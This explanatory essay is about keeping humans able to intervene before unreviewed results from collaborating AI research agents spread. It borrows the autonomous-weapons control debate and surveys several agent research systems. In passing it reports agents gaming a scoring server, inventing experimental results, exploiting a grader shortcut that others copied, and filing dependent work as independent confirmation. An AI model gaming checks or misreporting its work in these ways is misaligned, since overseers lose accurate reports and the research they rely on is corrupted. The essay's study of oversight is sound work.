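# Intervening before unreviewed results spread through automated research

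## What it means to be able to intervene

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets experiments with little or no human direction at each step. When research agents work in groups, one can post a result and another can design its next experiment around it without a person looking at the result first. If the result is wrong, the practical question is whether a human can still change the outcome.

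In a hypothetical case, an agent posts to a shared log at 11 p.m. that a new filter for training data cuts training costs by a third without changing accuracy. The finding is wrong because a bug made the agent's script score the old model twice instead of testing the new one. By 2 a.m., two other agents have used the filter in their own experiments and posted the results. By 5 a.m., a fourth agent has trained a model that relies on one of those posts, and a fifth has dropped a rival method because the filter seemed to make it pointless. At 8 a.m., an automatic job emails the new figures to a partner company. A researcher reads the original post at 9 a.m., finds the bug by 9:30, and writes "wrong, do not use" underneath it.

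The researcher is right, but the comment alone changes very little. The two later posts are still in the log, the trained model is still in the shared folder, and the rival method is still off the list.

The original post was an unreviewed result, which means a finding, dataset, piece of code or trained model that no human has checked. Automated checks don't count as review, so the script's output would still be unreviewed even if the script had passed every software test in the laboratory. A dependent is any later experiment, claim, model or decision that uses a given result, directly or through other results. The trained model and the decision to drop the rival method are therefore both dependents of the faulty post, even though the agent that trained the model may never have read that post. A dependency cascade is the growing set of dependents that forms on one result before anyone reviews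 it. Its speed depends partly on the cycle time, which is the time from reading an earlier result to producing a new one that others can use. The cycle time in the example is about three hours.

### Timely intervention in the weapons debate

The most careful thinking about late human judgements comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. Article 36, a British non-profit that works for public scrutiny of weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, explained it in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a background paper for a meeting of experts in Geneva in April 2016.

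Moyes starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicated it, without any clear awareness of what is going on, does not exercise control in a substantive sense. Some human control is necessary, then, and it has to amount to something. Moyes proposes four key elements:

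- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting;
- people who judge and act in time, with "a potential for timely intervention" afterwards;
- accountability, both for the commander and for those who build and maintain the technology.

Timely intervention is included because information goes out of date. A commander approves an attack based on what is true at that moment, but people may later enter or leave the area, or the commander's own aims may change. The longer a weapon operates alone, and the larger the area it covers, the less anyone can predict what it will do. Article 36's 2016 paper concludes that for a system that runs for a long time, some capacity to intervene, for instance by stopping it, "may be necessary". The paper ties the need for an off switch to how long the weapon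 keeps acting on an old judgement, rather than requiring one in every weapon.

The paper derives a stricter rule from the law of armed conflict. On its reading, that law addresses people, and only a person can apply a legal rule, though a machine can carry out a process. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, choose the means and, in certain circumstances, call the attack off. These duties apply to each attack separately. The paper therefore argues that a machine may not go from one attack to the next unless a person makes a legal judgement on each and a control system lets people act on that judgement in time.

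Moyes also worried that autonomous weapons would broaden the meaning of "an attack". If a whole operation counted as one attack, a single approval at the start would cover everything in it, including acts that would be illegal if judged individually.

The ability-to-intervene condition is the part of this that matters for research. It requires that a human judgement can still take effect in time to change what the system brings about. This is much narrower than meaningful human control, because a system could satisfy it and still be opaque, or leave nobody accountable for the harm it does.

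### The 2026 dispute over continuous control

Does the condition oblige a human to supervise a machine for as long as it runs? Governments argued about almost exactly this question in Geneva between 31 August and 4 September 2026, while their experts were finishing a text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. The arguments appear in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript produced by speech-recognition software. The transcript has "laws" for LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems) throughout, and quotations from it may contain other occasional errors.

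The dispute was over paragraph 36 of the draft. The chair had suggested that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine, from the anticipated effects of an attack, that it will comply with the law. Ireland thought this too weak. On 1 September its delegate proposed that people must also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation. He said that this did not imply constant direct human control and that existing state practice already met the standard. Ireland wanted to rule out a single decision before activation that stands in for human judgement indefinitely. The longer a system runs, the wider the gap between the judgement and the use of force, and the less the judgement means.

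Singapore objected that afternoon, in a second United Nations transcript under the same title. Its delegate said that giving effect to judgements throughout operation seemed to require constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. He also called it impossible in practice, since in air defence, for example, threats can arrive within seconds and a human is unlikely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully. Israel resisted any wording that could be read to mean ongoing control over a running system. Its delegate said human judgement can enter through the system's design, its operating limits, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it, without continuous supervision at every stage. The United States had made the related point that morning that weapons have carried automated controls for decades and that those controls give effect to human judgements.

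The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, focused on a weapon's effects. Its delegate said humans must control those effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit what the weapon does. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had also urged states to keep the practical measures attached to paragraph 36, which include limits on the types of target and on an operation's duration and geographical scope. At the meeting, the ICRC's delegate called these measures a minimum that states must not treat as optional.

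In reply to Singapore, Norway interpreted Ireland's phrase to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the outcome to the system at that point. Under this reading, nobody has to watch the system in between. Norway accepted that a decision before activation can sometimes be enough, but pointed out that Article 57 also contains a duty of constant care, which requires people to reassess when circumstances change.

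Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. If the text required only care, a diligent commander would meet the obligation no matter what the weapon could do afterwards. This distinction is useful well beyond weapons.

Singapore's objection looks strong against constant supervision, which Ireland had expressly disclaimed, but it is weaker against Norway's version. In an air-defence engagement that lasts a few seconds, people may have no new judgement to make, and the limits they set beforehand may be the only control possible. Norway and Israel probably don't differ much on that case. They differ much more over a weapon that patrols for days, because circumstances will change during the patrol and someone may well need to act on a fresh judgement.

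The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. A week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair told governments that the report required control and human judgement and specified how people exercise it. His summary did not mention a capacity to act throughout operation. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Before the adoption, according to another United Nations transcript, Turkey had stated that nobody should take the references to control and human judgement as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

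The Review Conference met in November and settled little of this. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that, after opposition from the United States, Russia, Israel and others, states reached a watered-down agreement that left open whether future measures would be legally binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reported that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Ireland's duty of retained capacity therefore remains a contested proposal, and no treaty on autonomous weapons supports it.

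### The condition carried over to research

The delegates in Geneva were talking about weapons, not laboratories, so applying the condition to research is an argument by analogy. In research, the condition would be that a reviewer's verdict must be able to reach whatever depends on a result before the point of no return.

The point of no return is the step after which correcting a result no longer undoes its main consequences. Intervention latency is the time from the appearance of a result to the moment a human decision about it has taken effect on its dependents. It covers the wait until somebody reads the result, the check itself, the decision, and the work of carrying the decision through. Write $L$ for the intervention latency and $T$ for the time from the appearance of the result to the point of no return. The condition holds when

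$$L < T.$$

Suppose that in the overnight case the email to the partner company was the point of no return. Then $T$ was nine hours. The researcher took ten hours to get to the post and another half hour to find the bug, so $L$ was at least ten and a half hours, not counting any time spent dealing with the dependents. Even an instant check would have been an hour too late, because the researcher didn't get to the post until nine o'clock.

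Several points from the weapons debate apply fairly well to automated research. Norway's reading allows agents to work all night without a human watching, as long as the verdict can still reach the dependents in time. Pakistan's distinction between care and capacity also applies, since a laboratory may employ excellent reviewers who read every result carefully a week after it appears, yet have no capacity to intervene. The ICRC's point about effects has a counterpart too, because a reviewer most needs to control what becomes of a result, which can go wrong long after the agent that produced it has shut down.

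The worry about stretching "an attack" also applies to what one approval covers. If a manager approves a research project at the start and treats this as approval of everything the agents later find, one human judgement can cover the release of hundreds of results. The condition therefore has to apply to each result. Norway wanted to limit the number of engagements a weapon may carry out before someone reauthorises it, and a laboratory could similarly limit how many pieces of work may depend on a result before a human looks at it. Italy's delegate opposed the weapons limit, arguing that it would not be an effective form of control and could lead states to field more systems. A laboratory could likewise get around a cap on each agent by running more agents, but a cap on each result would be harder to avoid in this way.

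Other parts of the analogy are weak. Article 57 does not bind laboratories, so the legal argument does not apply to them. That leaves the practical argument that a judgement is not much of a safeguard if it arrives too late to change anything. The stakes are also usually lower, since a wrong finding about a data filter wastes money and time but seldom hurts anyone directly.

Two differences make the condition easier to meet in research than in war. Nobody can take back a strike, but a laboratory can delete a model, rerun an experiment or reopen a decision, so a verdict may still be mostly effective after the first consequences. The laboratory also largely controls the pace. Its managers decide how fast agents may reuse each other's results and can make them wait, whereas the incoming missile sets the deadline in Singapore's example. Waiting takes time and leaves computers idle, and a laboratory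 racing its competitors may not want to accept that. That would be the laboratory's choice, though, while Singapore's objection was about what a human can physically do.

In one respect, intervening is harder in automated research than with weapons. A commander knows which weapon is in the air, but agents can copy a result into code, datasets and summaries that nobody has listed, so by morning the reviewer may not know everywhere it went.

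### Stopping, blocking and undoing

During the Geneva talks, Cuba asked for an effective capacity for "human intervention, correction or deactivation" of a weapon. These powers are worth distinguishing in research, because a laboratory can easily have one without the others.

Stopping agents means pausing them or switching them off, and is the closest equivalent to deactivating a weapon. If the researcher halts all five agents at half past nine, they produce no new dependents, but the existing dependents remain. The halt also interrupts any sound work the agents were doing, which gives people a reason to hesitate. If someone restarts the agents while the faulty post is still in the log without a warning they will heed, they may well use it again.

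Blocking the reuse of one result is more precise, because the agents can carry on working without drawing on the faulty finding. This works only if agents have to fetch results from a place where the block takes effect. An agent that saved its own copy of the filter at midnight can go on using it. A gate instead blocks every result or plan from being run, reused or released until it passes a check. Either way, a block that comes at half past nine leaves in place the model that an agent finished training at five.

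Under that model, the researcher must be able to undo a result's effects by finding the work that rests on it and correcting, rerunning or discarding that work. This requires a provenance record, which is a stored account of what went into a result and what later came out of it. The full operation, called withdrawal, consists of marking a result as invalid and carrying that change through to its dependents. The comment in the log only marked the result as invalid, which is the easier part.

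Undoing a false result means withdrawing only the dependents that lack other sufficient support. A support set is a group of evidence that together is enough to justify a claim, and a claim can have more than one. Suppose the rival method had also failed a test the week before, a human had checked that failure, and it was reason enough to drop the method. Then the fifth agent's decision stands, even though one reason for it was false. If the filter was the only reason, someone has to put the rival method back on the list.

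None of these powers applies to the email sent at eight. The researcher can send the partner company a correction, but if its staff have already acted on the figures, the laboratory has no way to stop them.

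## How agents reuse results that nobody has checked

In the overnight example, the agents found the faulty filter by reading a shared log. Research agents in real systems also reuse each other's code, trained models, datasets and papers, and they use each other's failures to decide what not to try. These kinds of reuse leave different traces, which affects how people can intervene. A copied model has a file name and usually a list of the models it was built from, but a decision to skip an experiment may leave no record.

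Many systems check results automatically before agents reuse them, though this doesn't count as review. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*, catalogued 139 public code repositories related to AI-assisted research and noted what accepts or rejects results in each. A program does this in 48, a language model in 33, and a combination of the two in 19. The other 39 have no such check, though the catalogue includes libraries and benchmarks that may not need one. The survey had no category for human review, so it doesn't show how often people also check the results.

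### A forum and a code store: the April 2026 study

The main case of sharing through a forum and a code store is a study Anthropic published in April 2026. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical account, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is a shorter summary for general readers.

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. People may face a larger version of this problem later, when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion. In the main task, a model reads two chatbot replies and predicts which one people prefer. The student trains on the teacher's labels, some of which are wrong, and the goal is for it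 to outperform the teacher.

Wen and colleagues measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered. Write $a_w$ for the weak teacher's score, $a_s$ for the score the strong model reaches with correct labels, and $a$ for its score under a new training method. Then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_w}{a_s - a_w}.$$

For example, if the teacher scored 60 and the student would score 80 with correct labels, a method that got the student to 70 would have a PGR of 0.5.

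Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each got a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and standard training code. They could submit predictions to a remote server for a PGR score, post and read findings on a shared forum, and upload or download snapshots of each other's code. Each agent started from a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight than others. After that, the agents had no prescribed workflow. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, read what the others had posted and decided what to do next. The published design does not require a person to approve posts or snapshots before the agents share them.

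Each fine-tuning run, in which an agent trained a model further on the task's data, took less than two hours. An agent could therefore read a finding and post a new one based on it within a few hours, similar to the cycle time in the made-up overnight case.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

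The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Two people can't work close to 800 hours in a week, and they were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test questions partly served as practice questions. Some agents gamed the scoring, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Even so, the best method also worked on two kinds of task that the agents had not used to develop it, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened results in coding.

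The researchers then tried one idea at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4. The method uses the strong model's own preferences to estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right, then retrains the student on the corrected labels. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this idea as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so its failure is only weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97. The researchers suspect they measured the larger model's preferences too crudely, by asking for a single-letter choice between two answers.

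A score of 0.78 can be correct and still be a poor basis for a decision about a production model. Agents who read it on the forum would have been right to build on it for the small models, but it would not have justified a manager's decision to change how the company trains its main product.

### Three ways of sharing findings

While building the system, Wen and colleagues compared three ways for agents to access each other's findings. In the first, agents searched a remote database by keyword. In the second, they used a remote search tool meant for deeper, multi-step searching. The third copied all the findings into every agent's sandbox, where the agent could browse them like any other files.

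Copying everything locally worked best. With a remote database, agents had to know what to ask for, and even with the more powerful tool they mostly typed keyword-like queries. Agents with local copies came across useful findings that they would not have known to look for.

The best-performing design was therefore also the one that exposed every agent to every finding. Under keyword search, a false claim about data filters reaches only the agents that search for something related to it, so a reviewer can rule out the rest. Once nine sandboxes hold the claim, the reviewer can't rule out any of the nine that way. Some of those agents may never open the file, but the reviewer has to check each one to find out.

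Local copies also make it harder to block a result, because a deletion has to reach nine sandboxes instead of one database.

The evidence for this comparison is thin. It comes from development logs, and Wen and colleagues say they did not validate it at full scale. They also give no figure for how much better the local copies were. But if the finding holds up, a laboratory that limits which agents can see unreviewed results will slow its own research.

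Other systems also use forums. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams of agents that work on complementary directions and share what they learn in forums. On the platform described in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026), agents can post mathematical constructions that are promising but not yet valid, and other agents can query these threads programmatically. A moderation model screens each post before it becomes visible. Posts are often less finished than results, so an agent that builds on one may be relying on a guess.

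### Code, trained models and datasets

A code snapshot is easier to reuse than a forum post, because the next agent can run it without understanding it. In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe a shared record they built for research agents at the chip company NVIDIA. The record uses Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of software, and each contribution is a commit, or saved version, that names the earlier commits it builds on. Over nearly 12 days, 13 AI workers published 1,703 contributions to one problem without human review. The workers had to set the starting weights of a small language model using 141 existing models but no training data.

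The best solution is a chain of 73 Python modules. Each module loads the one before it and modifies the model that comes out, so a mistake in the tenth module would carry over into the 63 that follow. The solution's full ancestry covers 145 commits from 15 accounts, and 115 of the 144 links between them connect different accounts. The workers repeated some of each other's experiments, and none of their 165 verification posts reported a failure. But a second account had reproduced the result for only 40 of the solution's 144 ancestors.

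Trained models spread in much the same way, and once they are merged, their contributions are harder to separate. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four Claude Opus 5.5 agents spent 104 hours turning a raw language model into a general assistant. They could fetch each other's checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and merge checkpoints by averaging the numbers inside them. A merged model carries some of the training of every checkpoint that went into it, including any training that went wrong.

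For most of the first 16 hours, the agents read each other's files but did not fetch each other's checkpoints. Then the operator told them that the team's result was what counted, and 56 seconds later one agent fetched a teammate's checkpoint. By the end, the agents had done this 57 times. Of the 32 checkpoints they evaluated after hour 84, 28 contained training by all four agents. If one agent had made a serious training error on the second day and nobody had noticed, almost every model left on the fourth day might have descended from a model with that error.

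The four agents shared a dataset before they shared checkpoints. Within the first hour, each chose the same public collection of worked reasoning as its main source, and it made up 76% to 87% of the public data in their first training mixtures. No agent ran a controlled comparison with another source. They checked format, length and difficulty but rarely whether the answers were correct. One agent noted that some answers looked like noise and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it. This isn't quite reuse, because outsiders made the dataset and the agents, as copies of one model, may each have picked it for the same reasons. But it creates a similar problem for a reviewer, because a fault in that collection would affect almost everything the team produced.

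Shared data can also make agreement misleading. *A Design Space for Data Agents* (2026) examines ten entries in a competition for AI systems that answer questions from files and tables. Six of them save prepared evidence, such as tables extracted from documents, and reuse it in later attempts. If five attempts give the same answer because they all read the same badly extracted table, their agreement is not evidence that the answer is right. Each of these systems reuses only its own evidence, but several agents that draw on one shared dataset would have the same problem.

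Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a system with a mode for building the dataset itself. Agents search telescope data for new objects, an automatic referee re-measures their claims from the raw data, and the system merges the accepted claims into one catalogue that every later agent extends. This check is better than none, but in a different run of the same system, an agent wrote a rule that scored results in the wrong direction, and none of the automatic checks caught it.

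### Papers that agents write for each other

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025), an early system, closely copies how human researchers publish. It gives AI laboratories a preprint server, which is an archive for papers that have not been peer reviewed. Each laboratory is a group of language-model agents that search the literature, run experiments and write a report. As soon as one laboratory uploads a paper, all the others can retrieve it with a search that ranks papers by how close their meaning is to the query.

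The laboratories had to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve 500 mathematics problems. Before each new paper, a laboratory read five earlier papers by agents and five from a public archive. Over 40 papers, one laboratory raised the model's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%. When Schmidgall and Moor withheld the agents' earlier papers, accuracy levelled off at about 73.8%. That difference of 22 problems is the study's best evidence that reuse itself helped. The agents also wrote sequels to their own work, such as "Meta-Mirror Prompting 2".

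Three laboratories that shared papers did a little better, with a top score of 79.8%. They reached 76.2% after seven papers, while a single laboratory needed 23. But they wrote 120 papers instead of 40 and cost about three times as much. The three averaged 78.7%, compared with 77.4% for three further runs of a single laboratory, a difference of six or seven problems. Sharing papers across laboratories may have made the search faster, but the evidence that it led to better methods is weak.

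Some of the papers contained invented results, including realistic accuracies that the program printed without running an experiment. People checked the code and output before Schmidgall and Moor reported any accuracy, which protected readers of their study. The other laboratories had no such protection because the design let agents read papers before anyone had checked them.

A later system, *FARS* (2026), splits the work into ideation, planning, experiment and writing. Each stage takes the previous stage's output from a shared workspace, with automatic checks between stages. One agent's output becomes another's input several times before a paper exists.

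### Autoresearch and its offshoots

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a much simpler program called autoresearch. It has one agent, one script of about 630 lines that trains a small language model, and one number to improve. The agent reads the script, changes something, and trains the model for five minutes. If the model then predicts held-out text better than before, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old version and tries something else.

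Each improvement the agent keeps becomes the base for all later experiments. Karpathy, in *AutoResearch Explorer*, puts the pace at about 12 experiments an hour. At that rate, if the agent keeps a change at the end of the first hour of an eight-hour overnight run, about 84 more experiments will build on it by morning. If the change helped only by luck, all of those experiments will have a slightly wrong starting point.

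VentureBeat reported that one overnight run completed 126 experiments. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, describes a longer run in which the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. The other 680 or so left nothing in the script, so later work could inherit far less than the number of experiments suggests. Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. That test, which a human had to run, is decent evidence that most of the improvements were not due to luck.

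Karpathy told his followers that the next step was to make the system "asynchronously massively collaborative for agents". The company Hyperspace AI had already started doing this. According to VentureBeat, 35 agents on its peer-to-peer network ran 333 experiments without supervision on the night of 8 March and shared their successes as they went. One agent found that Kaiming initialization, a way of choosing a neural network's starting weights, cut the model's error by 21%. Within hours, 23 other agents had worked the idea into their own hypotheses.

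This is the company's own account, which is one reason to be careful with it. Another is that Kaiming initialization is a textbook method that any of these agents could have known from training. The company also reports that the agents independently rediscovered other standard techniques within 17 hours. Some of the 23 may have arrived at the idea without help from the network, but the account doesn't show how many.

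### Choosing what to try, and false negatives

Agents influence each other's choices even when they share no code or data. In the April 2026 study, Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without separate starting directions. These agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own predictions, and progressed more slowly than agents with separate directions.

This kind of influence can be missing from the records entirely. Eight of the workers in Zhang and colleagues' run shared a machine and could see which programs the others were running. Several of them, including the worker that wrote the winning module, reported choosing an experiment based on what they saw. Nobody designed this as a way to share information, and the links between commits don't show it.

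*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a related problem among four agents that shared their attempts and notes on a programming task. Two of them started from the same earlier version, made the same change, and submitted it two minutes apart with the same score. The second agent had not seen the first one's submission, and it filed its result as an independent confirmation. The two agents did work separately on the last step, but any error in the version they both started from would have affected both results, so a reader who assumed they were fully independent would trust them too much.

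Negative results help researchers decide what to try next. In the NVIDIA run, 60 contributions were tagged as negative or null results, and later workers cited them when choosing a direction. *FARS* can turn a clear negative result into a paper. Wen and colleagues see a complete log of dead ends as one of the main benefits of automated research, because it can keep later researchers from repeating them.

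The same log can spread a false negative, a result in which a method that would have worked appears to fail. Wen and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which updates to the model grow out of control, making training unstable and the score terrible. A search procedure that receives only the score may abandon the whole direction. An agent that reads the training log could spot the fault, change a setting, rerun the experiment and perhaps get a strong result. Broken code could also produce a false negative. In AgentRxiv, the tool that repaired programs sometimes removed an error message by deleting the core of a method, and a low score after that doesn't measure how well the method works.

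A negative result may also hold only in the setting where the agent found it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, mostly failed on the small models in the April study, but Wen and colleagues think it might work on more capable ones. A forum post that reads "reinforcement learning doesn't help" would leave out that the models were small.

The four agents in Zhou and colleagues' study may have produced a real example. At hour 36, one agent noticed that all the team's models relied on a single data collection, and it trained a new line of models on other data. The new line scored about 55 when the team's best was near 62, so the agent dropped it. Another alternative was also dropped, and each got only one round of experiments. The comparison was uneven because four agents had spent many hours improving the main line, and nobody knows whether the alternatives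 would have caught up.

A false negative is harder for a reviewer to detect and trace than a false positive. When agents build on a false positive, they leave code, models and posts that a reviewer can inspect, and some of that work may fail in ways that draw attention to the mistake. When agents rely on a false negative, they decide not to run experiments, and they rarely record those decisions. If nine agents read that a method is hopeless and none of them tries it, they produce no files to inspect and no new evidence that could expose the error. The reviewer can correct the original entry, but has no list of the experiments the agents would otherwise have run.

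### How fast reuse happens

The table lists the speeds these projects report. The hourly rates for Agora and Athanor are averages over the whole run. The last row comes from a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Clark (2026) summarises the experiment in *Import AI 472*.

| System | Agents | Output | Time until an agent reused a result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
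| Anthropic, April 2026 | 9 | 800 agent-hours in 5 days; each fine-tuning run under 2 hours | Not reported | Wen and colleagues |
| AgentRxiv | 3 laboratories | One paper per laboratory every 1.36 hours | Not reported; papers open to others at once | Schmidgall and Moor |
| Autoresearch | 1 | About 12 experiments an hour | Next experiment, about 5 minutes (same agent) | Karpathy |
| Hyperspace | 35 | 333 experiments in a night | "Within hours" for 23 other agents (company's own account) | VentureBeat |
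| Agora | 13 | About 6 contributions an hour, 4 of them with a score | Within 6 hours for 194 of 232 new best results | Zhang and colleagues |
| Athanor | 4 | About 5 computing jobs an hour | 3 to 5.5 hours for one training method to reach three teammates | Zhou and colleagues |
| Google DeepMind | 100 | 34 problems marked solved in 27 minutes | Within 27 minutes | Clark |

The 800 agent-hours, the 333 experiments and the 1.36 hours per paper measure only how much the agents produced, and an agent can produce a great deal that no other agent uses. The same is true of the more than 50 solutions produced in 60 hours in another Anthropic study, from August 2026. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that agents wrote so many notes, drafts, proofs and programs in a few weeks that its authors would need an estimated several months to review them. That backlog is a serious problem for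 the reviewers, but it doesn't show how many later results depended on each unreviewed one.

The figures from Agora and Athanor are the best evidence of real reuse between agents because they rest on recorded links, fetched files and notes that credit the source. In Athanor, one agent found a way to stop its models from getting stuck in repetitive answers. It first used the method at about hour 13, and its three teammates had adopted it by hour 18.4. Other transfers took between about an hour and nearly a day. The 56 seconds before the first fetch is less useful because it is measured from the operator's message, and the checkpoints available to fetch already existed by then.

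The DeepMind figure also shows an unusual kind of reuse. A shared library automatically added every solution that an automatic grader accepted. One agent found an invalid shortcut that fooled the grader, and according to tbreak, others worked out the trick by reading the accepted files. Only about 14% of the agents used it, and most of the rest never noticed, but a few fast agents were enough to affect every remaining problem before a person was likely to look.

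In Agora, the six-hour figure applies to results that set a new record. Among those that other accounts picked up, the median result was picked up by three accounts. The workers soon abandoned most side branches. Agents look for the highest-scoring result and build on it, so a false result will probably gain dependent results much faster if it looks like a big improvement than if it looks ordinary.

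## How far a result spreads before a reviewer can act

If agents reuse a result every few hours, a twenty-minute check will usually come in time, but a week-long one will not. A simple model uses three numbers to estimate roughly how many dependents a faulty result will have by the time a human decision about it takes effect.

### A simple model of the cascade

The cycle time is $c$ and the intervention latency is $L$, both in hours. Agents can finish $L/c$ generations of new work before the decision takes effect. Each existing result, including dependents, gains an average of $r$ new uses per cycle.

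Start with one faulty result. After one cycle it has attracted $r$ uses on average, so the family has $1+r$ members. Each member attracts $r$ more in the next cycle, which brings the family to $(1+r)^2$, and so on. After $L/c$ cycles, leaving out the original, the expected number of dependents is about

$$D = (1+r)^{L/c} - 1.$$

This is the formula for compound interest, with reuse as the interest rate, but $D$ can't exceed the number of experiments the system can run in time $L$. If $k$ agents each finish one experiment per cycle, that limit is $kL/c$.

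The following example is illustrative. It assumes nine agents, as in the April 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, and a two-hour cycle, rounded up from that study's training runs, which took less than two hours. The values of $r$ are guesses.

Nine agents with two-hour cycles would run $9 \times 12 = 108$ experiments a day if no agent were ever idle. The real agents logged 800 hours in five days, or 160 a day, which is enough for only 80 two-hour cycles.

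With a latency of 24 hours, twelve generations pass before the decision takes effect. If $r = 0.3$, the original has about 22 dependents by then, a fifth of everything the agents ran that day. If $r = 1$, the formula gives 4,095 dependents, so the cap of 108 applies. With a latency of four hours and $r = 0.3$, only two generations pass and the expected number of dependents is about 0.7.

| Intervention latency | Generations | Experiments run (the cap) | Dependents at $r = 0.1$ | Dependents at $r = 0.3$ | Dependents at $r = 1$ |
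|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2 | 18 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3 |
| 8 hours | 4 | 36 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 15 |
| 12 hours | 6 | 54 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 54 (cap) |
| 24 hours | 12 | 108 | 2.1 | 22 | 108 (cap) |
| 48 hours | 24 | 216 | 8.8 | 216 (cap) | 216 (cap) |

Because $L$ is in the exponent, a modest delay can add a lot of repair work. At $r = 0.3$ the family doubles about every 5.3 hours, so a decision that takes effect at 5 p.m. instead of noon leaves roughly twice as much to repair.

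The formula also shows why slow review has been tolerable in human science. Suppose people take four weeks over each experiment and reuse each other's results at the same rate of 0.3 per cycle. A reviewer who takes eight weeks lets two generations pass, and the result has 0.7 dependents on average, the same number as with the four-hour reviewer of the nine agents. At a given reuse rate, this number depends only on the ratio of $L$ to $c$, and $c$ is falling. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026), an essay on AI-driven science, describes the time from hypothesis to result as shrinking from years to days, and *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes weeks-long cycles shrinking to hours. If review time stays the same, the number of generations per review rises by the same factor as the speed of research.

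### What the model leaves out

The cap is too loose because it limits only the total, and the nine agents can also run only nine experiments in any one cycle. At $r = 1$, the faulty result would gain one dependent in the first cycle, then two, four and eight in the next three, and at most nine in each cycle after that. The total after 24 hours is 87 rather than 108. At $r = 0.3$, the per-cycle limit makes no difference until the fourteenth cycle.

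A more serious omission is that reuse is very uneven. Agents never reuse many results and rely heavily on a few. If three of four faulty results have no dependents and the fourth has 89, the average is about 22, but none of the four is close to it. A laboratory that plans for 22 dependents per faulty result will do more than it needs to for the first three and be badly unprepared for the fourth.

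Agents concentrate on apparent improvements, which a bug can easily produce. An $r$ estimated from all results will therefore be too low for the false results a reviewer most wants to catch.

The formula would overestimate growth over several days, because agents lose interest in a result once somebody posts a better one. It also counts an experiment twice if it uses two members of the same family. It doesn't account for how much a dependent relies on the original, so an experiment that would have come out the same without the faulty filter counts as much as one that makes no sense without it. But the number of dependents can also exceed the cap, because the cap covers only experiments, and a dependent can be a decision, which uses no computing time.

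For these reasons the model is no good for forecasting. It is more useful for comparing two review arrangements in the same laboratory, since many of the errors will affect both.

### Where the time goes

Intervention latency has five parts:

$$L = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{queue}} + t_{\text{judge}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{carry out}}.$$

Noticing ends when a person knows there is a result to check. The result then waits in a queue until a reviewer is free. The reviewer judges whether it is right, somebody decides what to do about it, and people or software apply the decision to everything that depends on the result.

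In the overnight example from the start, noticing took ten hours and judging took thirty minutes. There was no queue, the researcher decided at once, and nobody carried out the decision. Halving the judging time would have saved fifteen minutes, while an alert that woke somebody at midnight would have saved nine hours. The laboratory would need someone willing to be woken, and the alert would have to be right often enough that they didn't switch it off.

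The time a reviewer needs to judge a result depends on what the agents hand over. Wen and colleagues say they spend far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than they would spend coming up with them. But two of them had spent seven days tuning older methods, so even a small fraction of the time it takes to invent a new one could be longer than a two-hour cycle. They also expect harder cases, because if developers train agents only for good scores, some of the agents' ideas may eventually become difficult for people to verify at all.

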